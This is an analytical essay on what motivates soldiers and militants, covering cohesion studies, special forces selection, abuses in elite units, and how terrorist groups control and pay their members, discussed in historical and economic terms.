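The dispute had political stakes because supporters of the American ban on openly gay soldiers said that their presence would damage unit cohesion. That argument is weaker if soldiers need only share a commitment to the job. Belkin directed a research centre that opposed the ban, which is a reason to check the evidence, but the statistical review came from researchers with no part in the dispute. A more serious limit is that most groups in such reviews were sports teams, laboratory groups and military units in training, whose members could fail without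 dying. Liking may matter less for a team's score than for whether a frightened soldier stays with his friends, and Costa and Kahn measured something closer to that willingness to stay.

Task cohesion is closer than friendship to the common payoff in team theory. But it doesn't require a shared ideology, because soldiers can be fully committed to holding a bridge without caring who wins the war.

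### Devoted actors in Iraq

Some fighters seem to care more about a cause than about their closest relations. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Ángel Gómez call a person a "devoted actor" if he holds a sacred value, which he will not trade for any material benefit, and feels at one with a group that shares it. In *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension*, Gómez, López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2017) interviewed captured Islamic State members, as well as Kurdish, Iraqi and Sunni Arab fighters near the front against Islamic State. They then tested their ideas in online studies with more than 6,000 people in Spain.

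To measure attachment to a group, the researchers showed participants pairs of circles, one for the self and one for the group, with different degrees of overlap. Those who chose complete overlap counted as "fused" with the group. The researchers also asked whether participants would give up a sacred value for money or for their family's sake. Participants used pictures of bodies of different sizes to show how strong they thought each side was, physically and spiritually. They were also asked which sacrifices they would make for the cause, such as losing their jobs, going to prison, dying or letting their children suffer.

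In its summary of the results, *Willingness to fight and die* (Horgan, 2017) links willingness to make these sacrifices with commitment to sacred values, readiness to put those values before kin, and belief in one's own side's spiritual strength. Young (2017) reported that commitment to the value mattered most, and that the value did not have to be religious. For many Kurdish fighters, it was a Kurdish homeland.

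A follow-up, *Spiritual over physical formidability* (Tossell et al., 2022), suggests that belief and comradeship work together. It reports 11 studies with 3,285 people in six countries. People who rated their own spiritual strength highly were more willing to fight and sacrifice for others. Among cadets at the US Air Force Academy, loyalty to the group statistically accounted for part of this link, so conviction may matter partly because it ties people more closely together.

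These studies mostly record what people say they would do. The Iraqi fighters had already risked their lives, which makes their answers more believable than those of the Spanish volunteers, but interviews at the front missed men who had fled or never enlisted. Fighting may also deepen conviction, since a man who has lost friends for a cause has more reason to call it sacred. The studies did not compare how well more and less devoted units fought. Devotion was high among both Islamic State's fighters and some of their fiercest opponents, so it can't by itself explain which side won.

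### Fear and initiative in the Red Army

Soviet soldiers had little time to make friends, because casualties and conscription quickly changed who was in their units. The state relied heavily on threats. An order in August 1941 allowed it to arrest the families of men who surrendered, and another in July 1942 set up blocking units to detain or execute soldiers who retreated.

Rozenas and colleagues, whose study of Soviet personnel records linked prewar repression to more obedience and less initiative, used a model to explain how fear could have both effects. Repression makes a man less willing to fight for the state, but it also makes him expect harsher punishment if he does less than he is told. For a man who does less than his orders require:

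effort = [m + r × (d × order − a)] / (1 + d × r)

Here m is a soldier's own willingness to fight, r is the repression he has seen, a is how much it alienates him, and d is how much it frightens him. A soldier who does more than his orders require has no punishment to fear, so his effort is m − a × r. Suppose orders demand an effort of 10, and r, a and d all equal 1. A reluctant soldier who would have given 4 without repression gives 6.5, but a keen one who would have given 14 gives 13.

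To test this, they linked the records of 11.6 million soldiers to the number of political arrests within ten kilometres of each man's birthplace. They compared men born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square, and separately compared men born near borders between regions whose security chiefs had differed in zeal. The table shows the change in percentage points when arrests rise from none to 32.

| Outcome | Average rate | Same small square | Across regional borders |
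|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Decorated for valour | 17.9% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

The fall in flight is only marginally significant, and flight is harder to measure because some of the missing had certainly died fighting. The evidence for changes in casualties and medals is stronger. These changes also appear among soldiers serving in the same unit at the same time, and commanders' files did not record how many of a man's neighbours the police had arrested. This makes it less likely that commanders produced the pattern by sending men from suspect areas to more dangerous places and denying them medals.

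### Staying, obeying and acting without orders

Much of the disagreement about combat motivation arises because researchers measured different things. Costa and Kahn measured who stayed, while MacCoun and colleagues focused on how well groups performed. Medals are a rough measure of what a man does beyond his orders.

Belief seems to increase this kind of initiative. *Propaganda and Combat Motivation* (Barber and Miller, 2019) used differences in radio reception to compare German soldiers with more and less exposure to Nazi broadcasts, and found that those with more exposure were more likely to win medals for valour. Rivalry can have a similar effect. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and Voth, 2022) found that when the German armed forces publicly honoured a fighter pilot, his former comrades shot down more aircraft but also died at a higher rate. The pilots shared a cause and training,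 but part of their effort came from the indexical goal of winning recognition for themselves.

| Motive | Staying | Obeying | Acting well without orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to comrades | Strong effect in the Union army | Depends on whether the group accepts the order | Little direct evidence |
| Commitment to the job | Little direct evidence | Likely to help if the order serves the job | Improves group performance, mostly outside combat |
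| Belief in the cause | Smaller measured effect in the Union army | A believer may refuse an order he thinks will harm the cause | More medals, which show boldness more than judgement |
| Fear of punishment | Small, uncertain reduction in flight | More soldiers fight until death or injury | Fewer medals |

Boldness without orders is useful only if the soldier judges the situation well. The Japanese officers who occupied central Tokyo in 1936 acted on their own initiative for the emperor, but he wanted them to stop. Commanders who expect to lose contact with their soldiers, as special forces commanders often do, therefore need to train the soldiers' judgement as well as secure their loyalty.

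## Elite military units

Special forces often work in small teams far from senior officers, so their commanders rely heavily on choosing the right soldiers. According to *Special Forces Assessment and Selection* (Skovlund, 2024), the US Army's Special Forces, known as the Green Berets, choose theirs in a 24-day course. The Jesuits, by comparison, tested a man for years before his final vows.

### A selection course

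In a study for the army's own research institute, Beal (2010), in *The Roles of Perseverance, Cognitive Ability, and Physical Fitness*, described these steps:

1. Recruiters check a volunteer's scores on an aptitude test and a fitness test.
2. He repeats the fitness test at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and cannot start the course if he falls short.
3. He takes written tests of intelligence, language aptitude and basic education.
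4. He attempts timed marches with a heavy pack, runs, an obstacle course and other hard events. He may withdraw voluntarily.
5. A board of trainers and leaders reviews everyone who finishes and decides whom to send on to the Special Forces Qualification Course.

Beal followed 824 candidates who started the course between November 2008 and February 2009:

| Outcome | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
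| Left because of injury or illness | 66 | 8% |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 298 | 36% |
| Finished, but the board turned them down | 110 | 13% |
| Finished, and the board selected them | 350 | 42% |

More candidates failed in later years. From 2012 to 2017, attrition was 64% for enlisted soldiers and 51% for officers, according to SOFREP, a military news site. The qualification course then removed 35% of the remaining enlisted soldiers and 27% of the remaining officers. At those rates, about 23 of every 100 enlisted candidates and 36 of every 100 officers would finish both courses.

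Beal also found that a candidate who did one standard deviation better than average on the first march had nearly six times the odds of selection. The same advantage on the fitness test multiplied his odds by 1.85, and on a questionnaire about perseverance, or "grit", by only 1.22. The figure for the march is partly circular, because the board took march times into account. But physical measures were also the best predictors of success in *Physical performance, demographic, psychological, and physiological predictors of success* (2019), a study of 800 soldiers on the same course. Coombs, in *Modeling Attrition in a Military Selection Context*, found the same on an eight-week special-operations course.

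Beal still thought perseverance mattered, partly because about 15% of the successful candidates had scored no better on fitness and intelligence than some of those who withdrew. This is weak evidence, because any imperfect test would produce some overlap like this. Rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth on the grit questionnaire would have excluded 36 men who withdrew, but also 29 whom the board later selected. The same cut on the fitness test would have excluded 58 who withdrew and 12 who were selected.

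None of these tests measured whether a candidate wanted what his commanders wanted. Because the course is hard, finishing it mainly shows how badly a man wants to become a Green Beret. That goal is indexical, meaning that it is about the man himself, and he may or may not also be committed to the army's purposes.

### What selection finds and what training adds

A hard course can raise the average quality of a class without improving anyone. Suppose half the candidates score 40 on an endurance test and half score 60. If all the weaker candidates leave, the average rises from 50 to 60, and an observer might mistakenly attribute the increase to the instruction.

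Some skills come from training, since few recruits arrive able to treat a gunshot wound. It is harder to know where calmness, judgement and loyalty come from. According to The Debrief, the army has measured soldiers before selection, after selection and at the end of the qualification course. These measurements can show that a soldier changed, but not whether he would have changed as much in an ordinary unit.

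A unit could test how much its qualification course adds to selection by admitting more men than the course can hold and letting a lottery decide who starts first. Researchers could then compare the first group with those still waiting. They could also compare the men the board only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since both finished the same marches. If these two groups later did equally well in similar jobs, the extra training would have added little to the abilities that selection had identified.

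During the Vietnam War, the United States created many new special units and often lowered its selection standards to fill them. Horn (2007), in *When Cultures Collide*, writes that the quality of their soldiers fell as a result. This suggests that training could not fully replace selection, although such rapid growth probably strained the training too.

### Whether elite units are worth their cost

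Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British and Indian troops in Burma during the Second World War, objected that special units took the best men from the rest of the army. In a passage Horn quotes, he argued that this lowered the quality of the infantry in particular. He also thought it encouraged ordinary soldiers to believe only an elite could carry out difficult operations.

How much a regular unit loses when an elite unit takes a good man depends on who replaces him. Suppose a sergeant fights as well as one ordinary soldier and makes each of the ten men he leads 20% more effective. He is then worth three soldiers to his squad. If nobody else can lead it, he must be worth more than three soldiers to the elite unit to justify the move. If the next man in line can make the squad 15% more effective, the loss is only 1.5 soldiers. Slim's objection is therefore strongest in an army that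 is short of leaders.

An elite unit that relies on other units for recruits also has a principal-agent problem, because the commanders of those units have a reason to keep their best men and send their worst. *Notes on Military Elite Units* (Bounds, 1984) reports that when Canada and the United States formed the First Special Service Force during the Second World War, most of the American "volunteers" came from military jails and similar places. The force had to replace them before training began.

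Floca (1997) defends elite units in *Elite Forces*, arguing that they can return leaders to the wider army. His best example is the Palmach, a Jewish force founded in Palestine during the Second World War. All three of Israel's front commanders in the 1967 war were former members. These commanders might have risen anyway, since the Palmach attracted able people and Israel built its army partly around them.

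Some elite units have achieved a great deal with few people. Floca credits the British Special Air Service (SAS) with destroying about 400 German aircraft on the ground in North Africa, although it rarely had more than a couple of hundred men. But Horn reports that 64% of the men on the first SAS raid became casualties. He also reports that 79% of the commandos who raided the French port of St Nazaire in 1942 were killed or captured. That raid wrecked the only Atlantic dry dock large enough for Germany's biggest battleship, so the losses alone don't show that it was a poor use of men.

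High pay can also produce results without much unity. The Flying Tigers, American pilots who fought for China on lucrative one-year contracts, claimed 299 confirmed Japanese aircraft and lost 12 of their own in the air, despite serious disciplinary problems and what Bounds calls a virtual mutiny. Fighter pilots' claims often exceed the enemy's real losses, but even a much lower figure would mean that these skilled pilots destroyed far more aircraft than they lost in the air.

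Eliot Cohen's *Commandos and Politicians* (1978) examined why democratic leaders favour elite units. In a passage quoted in Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Seductiveness of Special Ops?* (2015), he warned that the units' availability and past successes may distort how leaders see a problem. For example, a president with a famous raiding force may look for problems that a raid could solve. So the popularity of such units is poor evidence of their value. *The Rise of Special Operations Forces* attributes their recent growth to dynamics within the armed forces as well as outside threats.

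Bounds, who drew mostly on Cohen and the historian Roger Beaumont, concluded that the question of cost still needed an answer. Answering it would require comparing what an elite unit achieved with what the same men, money and equipment could have achieved elsewhere. The case for elite units is strongest when they are small and have tasks that ordinary soldiers can't perform. It weakens when commanders use them as regular infantry, as they did at Cisterna in Italy in 1944, where only six of 767 American Rangers escaped death or capture.

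### The Waffen-SS and the German army's elite

The Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the Nazi SS, is the closest thing to a test of an elite force based on ideology. It initially took volunteers who met strict standards of health and supposed racial ancestry, and taught them Nazi doctrine. Its best armoured divisions had a formidable reputation by 1943, but they also had advantages that most army divisions lacked. An SS armoured division normally had six battalions of motorized infantry, while an army one had four.

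Niklas Zetterling's *Normandy 1944* shows how much division size can affect a comparison. On 1 June 1944 the 12th SS Panzer Division had about 20,500 men, while Panzer Lehr, an elite army division built from instructors and demonstration troops, had about 14,700. The SS division would have had to achieve about 40% more to match Panzer Lehr man for man. Panzer Lehr was also better supplied with armoured vehicles for its infantry, so a comparison would need to account for equipment as well.

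The army's *Grossdeutschland* division was not part of the SS but gained a similar reputation. Like the three leading SS divisions, it had priority for good recruits and new weapons, and it received heavy Tiger tanks in 1943. This suggests that selection, equipment and experience explain much of what the best SS divisions achieved. The comparison does not rule out an effect of belief, because *Grossdeutschland*'s soldiers had grown up under the same regime and many were Nazis too.

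Total losses are weak evidence of SS fanaticism, though they are often cited as a sign of it. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimated that about 314,000 of 900,000 Waffen-SS men died, or 35%, compared with about 31% of the men who served in the army. The gap is modest and may partly reflect the army's larger share of men in rear areas and garrisons. Heavy losses can also result from poor tactics. Army officers complained early in the war that SS units wasted lives through recklessness and inadequate training.

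The Waffen-SS grew to almost 600,000 men by mid-1944 and took in many conscripts and foreigners. Many of its later divisions fought poorly, but they also had worse equipment, less training and less committed recruits, so the effect of belief can't be separated from the rest. The growth made Slim's objection more serious. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein complained in his memoirs that the SS had used up men whom the army needed as sergeants. He had a motive to distance the army's reputation from that of the SS, but the complaint is plausible for a force of this size.

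### Algiers, 1961

In April 1961 four retired French generals tried to seize power in Algeria because President Charles de Gaulle was preparing to negotiate its independence. Their main force was the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment of the French Foreign Legion. The regiment, led by its acting commander, Hélie de Saint Marc, occupied the key points of Algiers overnight.

Saint Marc told the court that tried him that the army had promised to protect Algerians who sided with France. He had earlier obeyed an order to abandon villagers in Indochina who had trusted him, and he did not want to do so again. His aim resembled the one the government had given the army for years, and he and many other officers kept their goal after the government changed its policy.

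Most of the legionnaires were foreigners, who had less reason to care who governed Algeria, and they followed their officers. The regiment's discipline worked as intended at every level below its commander, which made the regiment useful to the plotters. The members of a unit can therefore agree with one another without agreeing with the government they serve, and a government that measures only a regiment's cohesion will not notice when this happens.

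Conscripts made up much of the rest of the French army in Algeria. On 23 April, many heard de Gaulle on portable radios ordering soldiers not to obey the plotters, and they refused to cooperate with the putsch. The army had selected and trained them less rigorously than the paratroopers, yet they obeyed the government. They also wanted to go home, so their obedience doesn't show greater devotion to the state. The putsch collapsed within days, and the government dissolved the regiment on 30 April.

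### The Canadian Airborne Regiment in Somalia

On 16 March 1993 Canadian soldiers in Somalia caught Shidane Arone, a 16-year-old who had entered their camp, and beat and tortured him to death. Other soldiers heard his screams or saw him during the beating, but nobody stopped it. The men belonged to 2 Commando, one of three subunits of the Canadian Airborne Regiment.

The anthropologist Donna Winslow studied the regiment for the public inquiry that followed. In *Rites of Passage and Group Bonding in the Canadian Airborne* (1999), she described initiations in which newcomers accepted pain and humiliation to prove themselves to their peers. A video of one such initiation in 1992 showed soldiers racially abusing a Black comrade. Winslow argued that these rites created an intense loyalty to the small group that could undermine the wider chain of command.

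A warning came in October 1992, before the regiment left Canada, when someone burned a sergeant's car at its base and members of 2 Commando would not identify the culprits. The regiment's commanding officer considered leaving 2 Commando behind unless they came forward. His superior opposed the idea, had wider doubts about the commander's leadership, and had him replaced. 2 Commando then went to Somalia with the rest of the regiment.

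The kind of ties that kept many German soldiers fighting also made it hard for a Canadian soldier to report a friend. Suppose six soldiers witness a crime, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all six stay silent is 26%. If they all follow a single decision, with the same 20% chance of reporting, the chance of silence is 80%, and their commander is no more likely to hear of the crime than if only one soldier had seen it.

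The regiment's bonds were one cause among several. The inquiry also criticized the regiment's leaders, its preparation for the mission and the selection of its soldiers, some of whom came from units that wanted to be rid of them. The government disbanded the regiment in 1995, after Canadian television showed videos of its conduct.

### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

In 2015 Australia's special-operations commander asked the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets to study his organization's culture. Soldiers told her about unlawful killings, and in 2016 the military began an inquiry under Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general. His report, published in redacted form in 2020, found credible evidence that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 Afghan prisoners and civilians.

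Brereton placed most of the responsibility on patrol commanders, usually corporals and sergeants, who led about half a dozen men. He found that some had made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers also placed weapons or radios beside bodies so that photographs would support a false report. He found no evidence that more senior officers had known of the killings, though he held them morally responsible for what happened under their command.

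A soldier who has been blooded by killing a prisoner can't easily report his patrol without exposing himself to a murder charge. This keeps him silent even if he has stopped believing in the group. A strict church's dress code doesn't have this effect, because a member can abandon it by leaving.

Criminal cases have been slow. Oliver Schulz, a former SAS soldier, was the first Australian veteran charged with the war crime of murder under domestic law. Helmet-camera footage from 2012 allegedly shows him shooting a man lying on his back in a wheat field, according to TRT World's *Australian soldier charged of killing an unarmed Afghan freed on bail*.

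The second was Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living veteran. He had sued newspapers for defamation and lost in 2023, when a judge found allegations that he had killed unarmed Afghans substantially true. Civil cases require a lower standard of proof than criminal ones, as Report's *Top Australian soldier charged with war crimes to remain in jail* (2026) notes. Police arrested him in April 2026. He was charged in court with two counts of war crime murder and three of aiding or abetting it, according to Associated Press' *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026). Meta.mk's *Пет обвиненија за убиство, австралискиот војник Бен Робертс-Смит се суди* reports that prosecutors allege both blooding and planted evidence. Roberts-Smith denies the charges and repeated his denial in a radio interview that October, according to The New Daily's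 *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

These cases can't show whether elite units commit more crimes than others. Inquiries examine units where something has already gone wrong, special forces may spend more time taking prisoners, and ordinary infantry have also committed massacres, as an American company did at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. The cases do show how misconduct can stay hidden in a unit that performs well by the measures its superiors can see, since a patrol that reports unlawful killings as combat deaths looks more successful after each one.

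A unit's reputation can also discourage outsiders from asking questions. A British inquiry is examining whether UK special forces killed Afghans unlawfully between 2010 and 2013. Christopher Green, an army reservist, testified that he had raised concerns about a raid that killed three brothers, whom intelligence officers believed to be farmers. He said that people strongly resented his questioning the SAS, and that one man called him a "Taliban-loving apologist" (Bicer, 2026, *British inquiry hears claims of prisoner abuse, unlawful killings*).

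## Militant organizations and their accounts

Militant groups have no courts or public inquiries to examine their members' conduct, so their leaders do it themselves, often in writing. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to Abu Khabab, an explosives expert, about a family trip to Egypt. Abu Hafs had obtained 75,000 rupees for the tickets, but Abu Khabab had made reservations for 40,000, kept the rest, claiming it as his right, and given the accountant no voucher. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes the letter, which lists six such errors. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) reports that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, rebuked members in Yemen for buying a fax machine when the old one still worked.

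Other militant groups had quarrels like al-Qaeda's. Shapiro and Siegel studied 90 memoirs by members of violent underground groups active since 1880. Fifty-seven described significant conflicts between what leaders and members wanted, and 25 mentioned monitoring that put the group at risk. A small West German group robbed several banks in 1975 and then split over how to spend the money. The memoirs can't show how common such conflicts are across all militant groups, since few members write one and only eight came from jihadists. But most of the writers looked back on their groups with approval, so they had little reason to exaggerate the quarrels.

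Records can do great harm to a secret organization. In 1986 French police found a cache of documents belonging to the Basque group ETA in a chair factory and used them to carry out damaging raids. The next year they caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart of its structure.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) explains why leaders take this risk:

1. Leaders can't do everything themselves, so they delegate.
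2. The people they rely on often disagree with them about targets, money or risk.
3. To control these people, leaders have to send instructions, find out what happened, and reward or punish.
4. This requires messages and records, which the authorities can intercept or seize.
5. Leaders who communicate less are safer, but their members may waste money or attack people whom the leaders wanted to spare.

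Marone (2014) notes in a review that, under the argument, delegation would cause no trouble if all members were perfectly committed and knew what their leaders knew. Even then, they would need some way to share that knowledge, as the Jesuits did. Gerry Bradley, a Provisional IRA commander in Belfast, demanded daily reports in 1973 to keep his subunits' plans from conflicting.

Records also help leaders discipline people they cannot easily replace. Suppose a leader has only two men who can handle money, one good and one mediocre. If he always returns to the good one, that man risks nothing by keeping some of the money. The leader can make him more careful by giving the next few jobs to the mediocre man whenever a job fails, even though he expects them to go worse. This works only if the leader remembers past failures and the good man expects him to stick to the rule. Shapiro and Siegel argue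 that written records preserve this memory when leaders die or go to prison. Their model also explains why a group might knowingly keep half-hearted members.

### Disagreement among people who risk death

People who risk their lives for the same cause can still disagree about how to serve it, as the Bolsheviks did. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) distinguishes a person's underlying preferences from his induced preferences, which also depend on what he knows and how he interprets it.

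Some of the disagreement comes from recruitment, because people who are good at violence often want more of it than is politically useful. Lenin complained about this in some of his party's fighters. Members in hiding also know less about public opinion than leaders abroad do. Between 1979 and 1982, local cells in Syria repeatedly launched attacks that their leaders outside the country opposed. Long isolation can also lead members to value action for its own sake.

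Two disputes in Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian Islamist group, show the difference between these causes. In 1999 its leader ordered members to join communal fighting in Ambon. They resisted for months because they thought the conflict was about migration, while he thought it was about religion. In 2004 a member refused to support a campaign against Americans, saying he had "a different understanding of jihad". Better information might have settled the first dispute, but the second was about the group's purpose.

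Members may also ignore rules meant to protect them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Secret cache of al Qaeda messages to Osama bin Laden corroborates Bureau* (2015) reports that an American strike in 2010 killed 20 al-Qaeda members who had gathered for the festival of Eid, despite an order limiting gatherings to five people. Subordinates are sometimes more careful than their leaders. The historian Nelly Lahoud said in the Hoover Institution's *The Caravan Notebook* that Osama bin Laden proposed a faster way to release his statements in 2010, and his top associate refused because it would endanger them.

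### When leaders can keep control

Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, describes a leader who can tell a member which of two actions he prefers and can punish him afterwards. The member expects to do a second job if he keeps his place. The leader can rely on obedience in the first job if three conditions hold:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The member fears punishment enough to obey | r ≥ (1 − δ) × t |
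| The leader would punish disobedience but not obedience | ρ − ρ₂ ≤ s / (δ × b) < 1 − ρ₂ |
| The order is worth the risk of sending it | c ≤ ρ × [s + b × (1 − δ × (1 − ρ₂))] |

Here t is what the member gains from getting his way, and r is what he loses if punished. The leader gains b from getting his way, loses s if he punishes the member, and runs a risk of c when he sends an order. ρ is the chance that the member would choose differently from the leader, and ρ₂ is the chance that a replacement would. Both men give the second job a weight of δ, which falls as the authorities become more likely to kill or capture members.

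If δ is 0.8, the punishment must be worth at least 20% of what the member would gain by disobeying. If government pressure cuts δ to 0.3, the punishment must be worth at least 70% of that gain, because a member who doesn't expect to last long has less to lose. Pressure therefore makes members harder to discipline, in addition to making messages more dangerous.

In this model, common goals and common information can replace some communication. Suppose δ is 0.8, b is 10 and s is 2. If ρ is 0.3 and ρ₂ is 0.2, the leader will accept a risk of up to about 1.7 to send an order. If ρ is 0.1 and ρ₂ is 0.05, he will accept a risk of up to about 0.4, because the member will probably do what the leader wants without an order. Jesuit formation was supposed to serve the same purpose for missionaries beyond the reach of Rome.

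The model implies that leaders should want tighter control when choosing the wrong target would do more harm and when members are less sure which choice serves the cause. Leaders should have less control when members strongly prefer their own way or when communicating with members and punishing them have serious drawbacks.

Shapiro tested his theory on Northern Ireland, among other places. The Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist group that wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, fits the condition about punishment. In the first example, a leader's threat to punish stops being credible once punishing lowers his payoff by 6.4 or more. David Ervine, a former member who became a politician, told Shapiro that the group's leaders left "heinous and counterproductive" violence unpunished in the late 1980s because they needed the support of the rank and file. Shapiro acknowledges that Ervine had an interest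 in presenting the leaders as moderates, so his account supports the theory only modestly.

The Provisional IRA, which wanted a united Ireland, fits Shapiro's theory less well. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its fighters into small cells, set up an internal security squad and created a northern command. Under the theory, greater secrecy should have greatly reduced the leaders' control. But Shapiro found that the group became more secure and efficient "without a huge drop in control", and conceded that this appears to contradict his framework. He attributed this to the IRA's new "organizational technology", which he thought was rare among such groups.

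Marone asks what counts as such technology and whether it is really rare. One could use it to explain any improvement in both secrecy and control, which would make the theory hard to refute. The IRA may also have been badly organized before 1976. A group that wastes effort can improve both secrecy and control, and it faces the trade-off only once it has removed the waste.

### What al-Qaeda in Iraq paid

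Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, which renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq in 2006, left unusually full accounts. Its rules required anyone who received money to sign for it and sign again to show how he had spent it. The reports that Shapiro and Siegel examined grew more detailed over time. One from late 2006 covered nearly two months and grouped expenses into broad categories, while one from early 2007 covered 15 days and listed every payment. Leaders wanted to show local people that the group was honest. In 2004 they had publicly disowned men who robbed people in its name.

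Bahney, Iyengar and colleagues (2013), in *Insurgent Compensation*, analyzed 3,799 payments that the group made to at least 2,080 people in 2006 and 2007. Its written rules set a fighter's salary at 60,000 dinars a month, about $41, plus 30,000 for each dependant. Pay continued if he was killed or captured. In practice payments varied, and averaged as follows:

| Province | Average monthly pay (dinars) | In dollars, at the same rate | Monthly combat incidents per 100,000 people |
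|---|---|---|---|
| Anbar | 126,306 | $86 | 94.5 |
| Diyala | 100,781 | $69 | 41.7 |
| Ninewa | 134,565 | $92 | 21.7 |

Unskilled jobs in Baghdad had paid $50 to $100 a month in 2004, so the totals were within that range. But an earlier study had found that the group's fighters in Anbar were more than 47 times as likely to die as Iraqi men in general. The pay hardly compensated them for this risk, and it was highest in the least violent of the three provinces.

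Bahney and colleagues estimate that pay was lower where violence was higher. This result is weaker than it looks, because in their *Online Appendix for "Insurgent Compensation"*, six measures of violence fit the data exactly equally well in models that control for province and year, and the measure for suicide attacks has the opposite sign. This suggests that all six estimates rest on the same difference among a few provinces and years. The evidence that the group paid no large premium for danger is much stronger. Family mattered more than danger, since married men received about 80% more than unmarried ones.

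Low pay may have helped screen recruits. If the group had more willing recruits than it needed, it could offer enough to support a family but too little to attract people who only wanted money. Of the payments to people whose status is known, 44% went to families of the dead and captured. These payments look like insurance. They may also have shown recruits that the leaders cared about their members, since the group could have spent the money on attacks.

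These records suggest that the fighters wanted something besides wages, but they don't show that it was ideology. A man might have joined for revenge, status, protection or promotion, or because the war had destroyed his other prospects. He might also have made more from theft than from his wages. Even if belief attracted most of the fighters, their leaders still required them to sign for the money they handled.

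### Religious clubs and betrayal

A member who sells information to the enemy can do far more damage than one who inflates his expenses. Suppose an operation needs ten people and each has a 95% chance of staying loyal. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay loyal is about 60%. Raising each person's chance to 99% raises the group's to about 90%.

Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, argued that radical religious groups have an advantage in preventing betrayal by their members. They extended Iannaccone's club model, in which required sacrifices act as costly signals of commitment. Groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah also provide schools, health care or welfare, which members lose if they betray the group.

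One of their examples is the Taliban's protection of trade routes in Afghanistan. Guards at N checkpoints protect a convoy worth B, and any of them could steal it. In a simplified version of the model, a guard stays loyal if:

B / N + D + S ≥ B + w

D is the satisfaction a guard gets from doing his duty, S is the value of the group's services to him, and w is what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose there are ten guards, and D and S together are worth £500 to each. A guard who could earn £140 elsewhere will protect a convoy worth up to £400, while one who could earn £320 will steal any convoy worth more than £200. If the group demands years of religious study that leave its members with few other prospects, the second guard is unlikely to join. Better services also let the group safely trust members with more valuable convoys.

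Berman and Laitin tested the model on attacks in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. Groups that provided services killed more people than others, whatever type of attack they used. Hamas and Hezbollah also carried out deadlier suicide attacks than Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which had a similar view of religious war but provided few services. This is evidence that doctrine alone does not explain the groups' effectiveness.

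However, Berman and Laitin inferred lower defection from how deadly the groups were, without counting defections. They also compared very few organizations, which differed in size, funding and popular support. A strong group can better afford to run clinics, and grateful neighbours may be less willing to inform on it even if its members are no more loyal. Religion is also not necessary for a group to organize suicide attacks. The Tamil Tigers, a nominally atheist group in Sri Lanka, carried out more of them than any other organization in the 1980s.

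The theory is also more about betrayal than disagreement. Shapiro's *Terrorist Decision-Making* describes Hamas as a group that seems to have handled difficult politics well despite deep internal divisions.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State of Iraq, sent Abu Mohammed al-Julani to Syria in 2011, where Julani built the Nusra Front. In April 2013 Baghdadi announced that he was merging the two organizations. Julani refused and pledged obedience directly to Zawahiri, who had succeeded bin Laden. Zawahiri annulled the merger, but Baghdadi defied him. The two groups were fighting each other by early 2014, and in February al-Qaeda disowned Baghdadi's group. That June, Baghdadi's group captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, declared a caliphate with him at its head, and shortened its name to the Islamic State.

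| Dispute | Al-Qaeda's leaders | Baghdadi's group |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Baghdadi had promised to obey Zawahiri | The ruler of a state does not answer to the head of an organization |
| Territory | Baghdadi should keep to Iraq and leave Syria to Julani | Borders drawn by colonial powers have no force |
| Tactics | Win over Sunni Muslims, work with other rebels and avoid mass attacks on Shia civilians | Attack Shia civilians and make rival rebels submit |
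| Doctrine | Build support before declaring a caliphate | Declare it now and demand every Muslim's obedience |

Baghdadi and Zawahiri both wanted a caliphate, but this goal was partly indexical, because a caliphate needs a caliph and each side expected the other to obey. Baghdadi also had his own money, fighters and land, while Zawahiri was in hiding and had little to withhold from him, so the threat of punishment in Shapiro's model had almost no force.

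The split also shows the value of records. Baghdadi's pledge had been private, so in May 2014 Zawahiri had to cite old letters to prove that the Iraqi group was under his command. The group's spokesman replied that respect for al-Qaeda's leaders had never given them authority inside the state. Better documents would not have changed Baghdadi's mind, but they might have swayed the supporters both sides were competing for, who cared about oaths.

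Some of the doctrinal disagreement predated the struggle over power, which suggests that it was not just an excuse for that struggle. Bin Laden already had many doubts about a proposal to found an Islamic state in Yemen, according to a study of his letters by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Zawahiri had also warned years earlier that the Iraqi branch's beheadings were damaging its reputation among Sunnis.

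### How often rebels split

Splits like this are common, but researchers don't agree on a rate. Some count the rival organizations in a movement, which includes groups that were never united. Others count how often one organization breaks up, and the result depends on how long they watch. If groups have a 3% chance of splitting each year, about a quarter will split within ten years and 60% within thirty. Shapiro counts at least five groups that split from the IRA between the mid-1970s and 2008.

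In *Why Split?* (2012), Victor Asal and colleagues studied more than a hundred political organizations that represented ethnic minorities in the Middle East and found that those with factional or competing leaders were more likely to divide. The finding is partly circular, since a group with rival leaders has already begun to divide, but it suggests that how a group is led matters as well as what its members believe.

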